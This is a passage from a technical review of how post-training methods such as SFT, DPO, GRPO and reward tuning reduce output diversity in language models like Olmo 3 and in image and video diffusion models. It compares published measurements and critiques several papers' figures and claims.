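Some of the largest drops in diversity during DPO came with large gains in quality. On XSum, a news summarization task, the mean distance in the Instruct line fell from 0.282 after SFT to 0.083 after DPO. Over the same stage, the share of summaries that a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred to the reference summary rose from 52% to 94%.

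The RL-Zero models, which were trained without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity, probably in part because training changed them little. They also kept many of the base model's weaknesses. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge rated most of their stories about level with the base model's, whereas the final Instruct and Think models won 97% of their comparisons with the base model.

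After longer training on code rewards, one RL-Zero version solved 66.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, up from the base model's 1.6%. The mean distance among all its answers was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the mean distance among its correct answers was lower (0.071 against 0.123).

### Meaning, wording and contradiction

The Vendi score, computed from the same embeddings, fell from an average of about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 at the end of both the Think and the Instruct line. Because the embeddings are the same, this is not independent confirmation of the fall in mean distance. Variety of wording, measured by EAD, often moved the other way. It rose on 10 of the 15 tasks in each line:

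| Task | Vendi: base | Vendi: Think | Vendi: Instruct | EAD: base | EAD: Think | EAD: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

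Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content. Repetition within the base model's answers may also partly explain the tuned models' higher EAD, because an answer that repeats itself lowers EAD just as two similar answers do. Base models are prone to such loops in long texts, especially at low temperatures. When Karouzos and colleagues ran the base model with its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, its EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36. The base model's score therefore depends considerably on the sampling settings, though it was still far below the tuned models' scores.

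The fall in diversity of meaning is also easier to detect than to interpret. The final models' stories had a mean embedding distance of about 0.20 (an average similarity of about 0.80). As the dispute over the "hivemind" results showed, two answers to one prompt can be that similar and still contain different ideas. A more direct approach is to compare particular features of the texts. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines the emotional arcs of stories and how they open. Both became less varied after training, even with a training method designed to preserve diversity.

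The NLI scores fell on most tasks, but less sharply. In the version Karouzos and colleagues used, a score of 1 is neutral and a higher score means contradictions outweigh entailments. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested subjects, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other on balance, though their embeddings had moved much closer together. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects a real range of positions or incoherence.

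### Does visible reasoning narrow the answers?

Think models reason before they answer, which might make all 16 attempts more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that the models answered at once. First-attempt accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights rather than in the format of its answers.

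Their own figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On GSM8K the final Think model's mean distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it. On the three summarization tasks the distance roughly doubled:

| Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 |
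| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 |

Removing the reasoning also made the summaries worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the judge preferred the Think model's summary to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of bad summaries, and the distances do not measure how much. The general conclusion still looks sound, since on the other 12 tasks removing the reasoning changed the distance only slightly or reduced it. But it applies only to final answers. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the variety of the reasoning, which can differ even when the answers match.

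### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks where a program can check the result, Karouzos and colleagues computed the mean distance twice, first for all 16 answers and then for the correct ones only. If tuning merely removed errors, the first figure would fall and the second would stay the same. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

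$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{correct}}(\text{tuned})}{D_{\text{all}}(\text{base}) - D_{\text{all}}(\text{tuned})}$$

For the final Instruct model, the published distances give these shares:

| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Share remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
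| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the lost diversity comes from correct answers becoming more alike. For the final Think model, this share of the loss is similar or slightly higher on those five tasks, ranging from 65% on MBPP to 95% on IFEval. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83%) and mathematics (57% to 64%), and only 38% for MBPP. The distances in their table do not support the MBPP figure, which looks like the share due to errors instead.

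The share of the diversity loss that comes from removing incorrect answers is lowest on IFEval and highest on HumanEval. An IFEval prompt might ask for a text of a certain length or without commas, and many different texts would pass. The base model's correct answers were therefore nearly as varied as its answers overall, and tuning removed much of that variety. A HumanEval problem asks for a short function with specified behaviour. Most of the base model's attempts failed, and they failed in many ways, so removing the failed attempts accounts for nearly all of the loss of diversity.

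The HumanEval split is the least reliable, however, because the table behind it lists the base model's accuracy as 18%, while the main results list its first-attempt success rate as 1.6%. A different measure, which compares the structure of programs instead of their embeddings, still shows the same pattern. On HumanEval, correct programs from the base and Instruct models were about equally varied in structure, at 0.590 and 0.593. On MBPP, the figure fell from 0.927 to 0.693.

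All six splits may also be biased, because a problem counts towards the correct-only distance only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model did so on fewer problems, and probably on easier ones. On MATH-Geometry, for example, it was right 23% of the time and the final Instruct model 43%. The two correct-only distances therefore come from partly different sets of problems. If easy problems allow fewer kinds of solution, this makes the base model look too narrow and understates the real narrowing. Restricting the comparison to problems that both models solved would remove this bias.

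Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of majority voting, which means drawing many samples and taking the most common answer. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of that difference is because a model at 93% has little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On MATH-Algebra, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

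The pattern is similar on HumanEval when models get repeated attempts. The Think model solved more problems on the first attempt (88%, against 81% for the Instruct model), but the Instruct model solved more within 16 attempts (98% against 96%).

### How far the Olmo 3 results extend

The study covers one family of models at one size, and the training stages differ in data as well as method. The Think and Instruct lines used different examples at SFT and different pairs at DPO, and one line starts from an intermediate checkpoint of the other. Comparing them therefore can't isolate how changing the SFT stage alone would alter the effect of DPO.

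Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost so much diversity at SFT because its examples came from only two teacher models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) supports this idea, finding that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's outputs. But the two SFT datasets for Olmo 3 differed in other ways, such as whether they included written-out reasoning. More sources also made no final difference on PRISM, where both lines finished with 22% of the base model's diversity. On average, broader data preserved more diversity at SFT, but DPO then removed most of what had been preserved.

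Using a single temperature is a smaller concern. At its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, the base model had a mean embedding distance of 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the study's settings. Running each model at its own recommended settings would probably have made the measured loss of diversity somewhat larger. Karouzos and colleagues checked only the base model this way, so their results don't show whether the tuned models would regain variety at a higher temperature.

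A second set of measurements comes from the previous generation of the same family. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 from four stages of OLMo 2 7B. They scored variety by how well a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, could predict one response after reading the other nine. Their score is

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar{h}}$$

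where a_n is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the last response given the others, averaged over random orders, and h̄ is the average number needed when each response stands alone. Suppose each response alone needs 1 bit per byte, so that C is 0.5. If the last one still needs 0.8 bits after the other nine, the score is 0.40. If the ten are near-copies and it needs only 0.1, the score is 0.05. The factor C lowers the score of gibberish, which is hard to predict but not usefully diverse.

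| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about 76% of the total fall on the first set and 63% on the second, and DPO for 22% and 32%. The order matches the averages for both Olmo 3 lines, though the data and the measure are different. (A table in the paper gives a p-value of 1.0 for the fall at DPO on the first set. This is presumably a misprint, because the text calls the fall significant and it is large relative to the variation between prompts.)

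The size of the SFT loss in this study is less certain than its direction. Khoriaty and colleagues prompted the base model with plain text but used a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's turn from the model's, for the other models. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which such templates reduced diversity by themselves, so some of the SFT loss may come from the template. The score can also favour incoherent text. In a test on artificial examples using Qwen2.5-3B, scrambled responses of several kinds scored 0.29 and coherent ones scored 0.19. To compare texts of equal length, Khoriaty and colleagues also dropped prompts for which any stage produced a very short response, which removed 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts.

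Work on reasoning also suggests that models lose diversity during SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) tracks pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. As SFT raised single-attempt success, pass@k for several attempts quickly fell, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. The paper attributes the early fall to models settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer for each problem.

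Olmo 3 did not show the same fall at 16 attempts. The base model solved 76% of MATH-Algebra problems at least once, and the Think SFT model solved 79%. On MATH-Geometry, the rates were 50% and 60%. The Think SFT model's answers were much less varied, but it was no less likely to find a correct one. This might change with more than 16 attempts, because a model that rarely succeeds but gives varied answers gains the most from extra attempts.

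Most studies of larger models compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they can't show which training stage caused the loss. For example, comparisons of Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters found lower recall in the chat versions, and Yang and colleagues found that alignment tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations. Outside researchers cannot repeat the Olmo analysis on the leading commercial models, because their developers do not release the checkpoints from before and after each stage.

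A tuned model that is less varied than its base model may still be more varied than people. In the programming experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, the average similarity between two of a chat model's solutions was initially 0.74 to 1.64 times the human figure, depending on the model. A ratio below 1 means the model's solutions were more varied than those of the human programmers.

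## How much diversity do image models lose?

Tuning an image generator on human preferences can remove around half of the variety in its pictures. In the best before-and-after comparisons, researchers tuned a base model directly on a reward, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, so the loss of variety comes from the reward stage alone. The size of the loss depends on the tuning method, the reward and the measure, and some of it is only a change of style.

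### Three ways to tune on preferences

Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as a decision. The model sees a noisy picture and the prompt, its "action" is a slightly cleaner picture, and the reward arrives only when the picture is finished. DDPO and *DPOK* (2023) are two early examples. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, apply GRPO to image models. The advantage of picture i in a group of G pictures for the same prompt is

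$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Four pictures that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training therefore pushes towards the top picture just as hard when the scores are nearly equal as when they are far apart.

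These methods also learn only from pictures that the current model makes. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a kind of picture stops appearing in the samples, the KL penalty no longer provides a signal to bring it back.

Most reward models are neural networks, so backpropagation methods can calculate how a small change in the generator's weights would change the score, and adjust the weights accordingly. Doing this through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so DRaFT can limit the calculation to the last few steps, or even the last one. ReFL stops denoising at a random point near the end and calculates through a single step. These methods learn faster than policy gradients, but they push every picture towards whatever features raise its score. The effect extends beyond late details because the same weights also carry out the early steps. In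 Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues' *ImageReFL* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) gradually began to draw similar faces and repeated spots of light during ReFL training.

Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to image models, has the same ideal target as RLHF, so it could also reduce a model's diversity. Sorokin and colleagues say that training directly on preference data improves the usual preference scores only marginally. The loss of diversity may therefore be smaller too, but none of the comparisons below includes Diffusion-DPO.

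Without a KL penalty, an ideally reward-tuned model would produce only the top-scoring picture for each prompt, barring ties. DRaFT's developers tried to prevent collapse by randomly disabling more than 95% of the reward model during training, but the image model still collapsed. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) explain that the average over the randomly disabled versions is another fixed reward with its own top-scoring picture.

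### What the reward models favour

Most of the usual reward models build on CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers made them. The LAION aesthetic score is a linear predictor on top of CLIP that rates a picture's looks and ignores the prompt. PickScore was trained on the choices of web app users, who typed in their own prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. For ImageReward, annotators rated each picture's fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt before ranking the pictures overall. For HPSv2, annotators ranked pictures from ten generators and put image quality ahead of match to the prompt.

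Each reward model also has unintended biases. HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt for a minimalist picture that produced an oily, over-rendered image, which the reward model still scored highly. Jena and colleagues found that training on PickScore or HPSv2 makes pictures more cartoonish, even when the prompt is for a photo. Optimizing for PickScore also led to more nudity and sexualized poses. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it raised the share of pictures flagged as unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

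Tuning on a reward can also replace one interpretation of a prompt with another. In *DPOK*, the base model mostly produced whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses". After tuning on ImageReward, it drew flowers, and the score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The paper treats this as removing a bias, although Four Roses is a brand of whiskey and some users might want a picture of the bottle.

### Before and after tuning

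Liu and colleagues provide the most complete comparison. They tuned SD1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) on PickScore and measured diversity with DreamSim, CLIP embeddings, recall and the Vendi score. They rescaled the reward to run from 0 to 1. The table also includes CADS, a method that changes only how the base model samples.

| Model | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
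| SD1.5 base | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 79.0 | 0.27 |
| SD1.5 with CADS | 0.781 | 0.290 | 0.66 | 83.2 | 0.23 |
| SD1.5, DDPO | 0.397 | 0.106 | 0.22 | 39.2 | 0.59 |
| SD1.5, GRPO | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 36.9 | 0.59 |
| SD1.5, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.29 | 43.7 | 0.55 |
| SD3.5-M base | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| SD3.5-M, GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| SD3.5-M, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |

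After DDPO or plain GRPO, SD1.5 kept 40% to 53% of its diversity and SD3.5-M kept 46% to 58%, as measured by DreamSim, CLIP and the Vendi score. When tuned on HPSv2 instead, the two models kept 40% to 67%. The KL penalty recovered only a little of the loss.

Recall overstates the loss of diversity. The base models score exactly 1, which implies that the reference set is their own output. CADS makes SD1.5's pictures more varied by the other three measures, but their recall is only 0.66 because they differ from the base model's pictures. The fall to 0.20 under GRPO may also be partly due to pictures that differ from the base model's without being less varied.

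The Olmo 3 language models lost a similar amount of diversity overall, but mostly during SFT. DPO removed a smaller share than reward tuning removes from image models, probably in part because SFT had already narrowed the language models. The type of reward may also matter. Like the image models, the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from checks instead of preferences, and they lost little diversity. The language and image figures were calculated with different embeddings, so only large gaps between them are informative.

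### A new style or less variety?

If tuning gives every picture warmer colours, the pictures move away from the base model's without becoming more alike. FID and recall count this as a loss. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance, which compares only how widely two sets of embeddings spread:

$$\mathrm{SCD} = \sum_i \left(\lambda_i^{\text{base}} - \lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}\right)^2$$

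The λs are the eigenvalues of each set's covariance matrix, which are the variances along the set's main directions of variation. Suppose the base model's pictures vary along two features, with variances of 4 and 1. One tuned model shifts every picture by 5 units in the same direction and keeps both variances. Another keeps the average picture but cuts the variances to 1 and 0.25. FID is 25 for the shifted model and 1.25 for the narrowed one, even though only the narrowed one lost diversity. The spectral distance is 0 for the shifted model and about 9.6 for the narrowed one.

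The spectral distance also does not depend on which features vary. If a model stopped varying the age of the doctors in its images and varied the background by the same amount instead, the distance could still be zero. It also scores extra variety as no better than lost variety.

Jena and colleagues used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD1.4) and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2. For each version, they generated 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts, then plotted reward against FID, recall and the spectral distance. Higher reward came with lower diversity on all three measures, so a change of style cannot account for the whole loss. When Sorokin and colleagues tuned SD1.5 with ReFL, a logarithmic version of the spectral distance also worsened as the reward rose, and pictures for the same prompt grew more alike.

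A KL penalty reduced the loss of diversity, but its weight was hard to set. SDXL produced its best images at a weight of 10, but SD1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

### Keeping the base model's early steps

The early denoising steps settle what a picture shows and how it is composed, and the later ones add detail. Jena and colleagues use this to recover variety without retraining. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), blends the predictions of the base and tuned models at every step t:

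$$f_{\mathrm{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}} + \big(1 - \gamma(t)\big)\, f_{\text{tuned}}$$

The weight γ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The base model therefore determines the composition, and the tuned model finishes the picture.

AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity for both models tuned on PickScore, but its lead was smaller with HPSv2. AIG doesn't optimize any of the diversity measures, so they test it independently, but they favour it somewhat because they reward closeness to the base model, which AIG uses directly. A user study helps confirm the result. Across the four combinations of model and reward, participants judged AIG's pictures more diverse than DRaFT's in 77% to 87% of votes. AIG did little to improve the match between picture and prompt, since the base model had already determined where the objects went.

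Sorokin and colleagues use the base model for the first steps and switch to the ReFL-tuned model for the rest, instead of blending the two gradually. With SD1.5, this "combined generation" required the tuned model for about 30 of the 40 steps to reach good quality. They therefore developed ImageReFL, which trains the model for late steps by adding noise to real photographs, having the model restore them and rewarding the result. SD1.5 then needed the tuned model for only 10 steps, and SDXL for only 5.

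They measured per-prompt diversity as the average distance between DINO embeddings, which come from another image-recognition network:

| Model and reward | ReFL | ReFL with AIG | Combined generation | ImageReFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.172 | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| SD1.5, PickScore | 0.179 | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.153 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.209 |

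ImageReFL raised diversity by 21% to 71% over plain ReFL, although training didn't optimize this measure. It also improved FID against real photographs and won 69% to 77% of the comparisons on diversity in a user study. The table leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show how much of the original diversity ImageReFL restored.

ImageReFL's lower reward does not necessarily mean worse pictures. On SDXL tuned for HPSv2.1, plain ReFL scored higher on that reward (39.3 against 37.0), but ImageReFL scored higher on PickScore and ImageReward, which neither method had optimized. Some of plain ReFL's extra reward probably came from overfitting. ImageReFL's main practical drawback is that users need two sets of model weights.

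Training can also be designed to change the early denoising steps less. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, give these steps less weight in the objective, add a KL penalty and reuse varied, high-scoring images from earlier in training. Without the lower weighting, the reward eventually rose further, but diversity dropped markedly.

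Their results also show that models can reach similar rewards with very different levels of diversity. In one test, they tuned SD1.5 on the aesthetic score with a limited number of evaluations. Their method reached a score of 7.87 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.53. SEIKO, a rival method that also uses a KL penalty, reached a score of 7.80 with a diversity of only 0.24. SEIKO's images also matched the prompts much worse, with an ImageReward of −1.69, compared with 1.14 for their method. Neither diversity nor ImageReward was part of the training objective.

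### Preference mode collapse

Chen and colleagues call it preference mode collapse when a model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, tests four kinds of variety with 800 prompts each. The identity score is the average similarity between generated faces, so lower is better. The style score estimates how much of a collection of paintings the outputs cover. The layout score compares where objects appear in several pictures made from the same prompt. The tone score adds up the variation in brightness, contrast and saturation.

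They tuned FLUX.1-dev, a recent open model, on HPSv2.1 with several methods:

| Test | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face similarity | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reduced style coverage by 75% and variation in tone by 59%, but variation in layout by only 31%. The larger losses in style and tone are consistent with HPSv2.1's tendency to give higher scores to one glossy look.

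Only the layout test measures per-prompt diversity. The prompts in the other tests specify details such as a Rococo painting, an elderly South Asian woman or a dimly lit scene. A model that gives them all the same look has both lost variety and failed to follow instructions. Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, also fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

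The collapse depended on the reward. When Chen and colleagues expanded the reward to include CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt, Flow-GRPO's face similarity returned to 0.276, about the same as the base model's, and its tone score rose from 0.168 to 0.316. Style coverage improved to 0.133 but remained below the base model's.

Their own fix, D²-Align, corrects the reward before tuning the generator. With the generator frozen, it learns a vector b that shifts the reward model's embedding e of the prompt. The corrected embedding is

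$$\tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \mathrm{normalize}(e \pm b)$$

with ω set to 1.5. Training chooses b so that the untuned generator's own pictures score as highly as possible. The generator then trains on the corrected reward. This probably works in part because pictures that resemble the base model's already score well, which leaves less to gain from a glossy template.

D²-Align matched or beat the base model on all four tests, none of which it was trained to optimize. Twenty evaluators also chose which of the five models best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose D²-Align 34% of the time, the base model 27%, DanceGRPO 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%.

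However, the methods were not compared at equal reward. D²-Align reached 0.343 on HPSv2.1, while DanceGRPO reached 0.361 and Flow-GRPO 0.367. D²-Align and SRPO, the other method that kept most of its variety, also tuned the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Steps of different algorithms are not equivalent, but some of D²-Align's advantage may come from changing the model less.

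### Rewarding variety directly

Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, changes GRPO in three ways. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a tight cluster of them, which leaves out extreme scores. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim.

This bonus can change which finished pictures are best, which is presumably why it helps. Liu and colleagues claim that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but by their own calculation it adds up to a multiple of the finished picture's distance from the rest of its group, which differs between pictures.

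DRIFT's final models were on average 4% to 81% more diverse than those of rival methods. The DRIFT paper describes this as a comparison at equal alignment, but DRIFT's models also had higher rewards. On SD1.5, its reward was 0.92, compared with 0.59 for GRPO. Weaker tuning therefore doesn't explain DRIFT's advantage, but the percentages don't measure diversity at equal reward. The 81% figure is for recall on SD3.5-M, where DRIFT still lost most of the base model's recall. It scored 0.17, compared with an average of about 0.10 for the rivals and 1 for the base model.

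A more informative figure is how much of the diversity lost under plain GRPO DRIFT recovers. For the models tuned on PickScore, the published results give these shares:

| Measure | Part of DRIFT's training? | SD1.5 | SD3.5-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Yes | 52% | 34% |
| CLIP | No | 20% | 23% |
| Vendi score | No | 19% | 21% |
| Recall | No | 12% | 11% |

DRIFT also increases diversity on measures it did not optimize, but by much less. It recovers half of the diversity SD1.5 lost when measured with DreamSim, but a fifth or less on the other measures.

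### Guidance and few-step models

Classifier-free guidance, a sampling control that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, can reduce variety even without tuning. Researchers can cancel its direct effect by using the same guidance scale for the base and tuned models, but one scale may not suit both. Sorokin and colleagues found that their base models became much worse without guidance, while the tuned models worked best without it. Comparing each model at its best setting would therefore understate the loss from tuning, because guidance would already have reduced the variety of the base model's pictures but not the tuned model's.

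In the ImageReFL paper's experiments, ImageReFL used guidance for most of its steps, while plain ReFL used none. This difference puts ImageReFL at a disadvantage on diversity, but its images were still more varied than plain ReFL's.

CADS, which changes only the sampling procedure, raised DreamSim diversity by 0.03 on SD1.5 and 0.04 on SD3.5-M, whereas GRPO lowered it by 0.37 and 0.27. On this rough comparison, sampling changes of that size could not explain the loss from tuning.

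Few-step distillation, which trains a model to generate images in a few steps instead of dozens, can also reduce diversity. It doesn't explain the losses in SD1.5, SDXL or SD3.5-M, because the researchers tuned undistilled versions. FLUX.1-dev's developers, however, used distillation to build guidance into the model, so any diversity this removed was already missing from the baseline that Chen and colleagues used.

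### Who appears in the pictures

A model can lose variety in the people it draws even if poses and backgrounds still differ. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether reward models contribute to this loss. They searched for starting noise that made a model draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward. To classify the person in the new picture, they compared it with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

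Optimization with HPS turned 89% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of someone classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always still showed a White person afterward. Optimization with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male.

When the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White subjects mostly remained non-White. This is evidence against the objection that the starting noise was unusual, so any adjustment might have returned the picture to the model's default. The reward models also showed the bias without any optimization. Given closely matched pictures of different people, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for prompts such as "dishonest".

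This experiment changed the noise but not the model's weights, so it shows what the rewards favour but not what fine-tuning does. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two video models before and after preference tuning, using ten videos for each of 42 prompts about "a person" doing something. The first pair was ModelScope and InstructVideo, a version tuned on HPSv2. The second was VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo, a version tuned on several rewards and also distilled to run in a few steps.

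Cai and colleagues report each group's share as a deviation from an equal split. Their text assumes a split between seven groups, but the published deviations add up to zero only if the split is between the groups that actually appeared. That gives these counts out of 420 videos:

| Person shown | ModelScope | InstructVideo | VideoCrafter-2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 407 | 413 | 374 | 373 |
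| Anyone else | 13 | 7 | 46 | 47 |

By these counts, White dominance hardly changed with T2V-Turbo, though Cai and colleagues conclude that it fell. The deviation from an equal split shrank because the number of videos showing Black people dropped from four to none, and with one fewer group, an equal share rose from a fifth to a quarter. InstructVideo was slightly less varied than its base model, but the difference is only six videos. Both base models already showed White people so often that tuning had little room to increase their share.

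The shift in gender was also small. When the prompts named an ethnicity but no gender, the share of men rose from 74% to 76% in the first pair and from 88% to 92% in the second, though distillation may have contributed to the second increase. Neither study measured changes in age.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the reward itself matters. They tuned the same distilled video model on different reward models, and the people shown in its videos shifted toward whichever gender the reward model scored higher.

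## When is lower diversity only the removal of bad outputs?

Random text scores highly on many diversity measures, so the measured losses might mostly reflect fewer bad outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* provides evidence against this. It separated right answers from wrong ones and found that most of the lost variety was among correct answers on five of six tasks with checkable answers. But someone who wants many ideas may care more about the number of different good outputs than about how varied those outputs are.

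### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure of this, which they call effective semantic diversity. For K outputs to one prompt, let V(g) be 1 if output g passes a quality test and 0 if it fails, and let S(g) be its meaning. Then

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{\big|\{\,S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\,\}\big|}{K}$$

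The score is the number of different meanings among the outputs that pass, divided by the total number of outputs. A failure therefore lowers the score as much as a duplicate does.

Suppose three versions of a model each produce 16 outputs for one prompt:

| | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct outputs of any kind | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Valid outputs | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Distinct valid outputs | 3 | 7 | 9 |
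| Effective semantic diversity | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Distinct share of the valid outputs | 100% | 88% | 60% |

The preference-tuned model repeats itself most, yet it gives the user the most usable ideas.

### What happened with programs

Shypula and colleagues first applied the measure to programs, because a computer can check both validity and meaning. They removed the task from 108 competitive programming problems, leaving a description of the input, an example and a function name for each. The model could write any function that accepted the input. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they gave identical results on all the test inputs.

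They sampled 32 programs per prompt from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tülu models built on them, and repeated this with three styles of prompt. The table compares preference-tuned models with SFT models. Each figure is Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

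| Change from SFT | DPO | RL | DPO and RL together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | 0.51* | 3.19 | 0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39* | 2.49 | 0.77 |
| Variety of meaning, valid programs only | −0.71* | −3.12 | −1.31 |
| Variety of program structure | −0.90 | −2.43 | −1.30 |
| Variety of program structure, valid programs only | −0.35* | −0.28* | −0.32* |

As in the 16-sample example, the preference-tuned models' valid programs duplicated each other more often, but the models produced enough additional valid programs that the total number of distinct ones was still higher.

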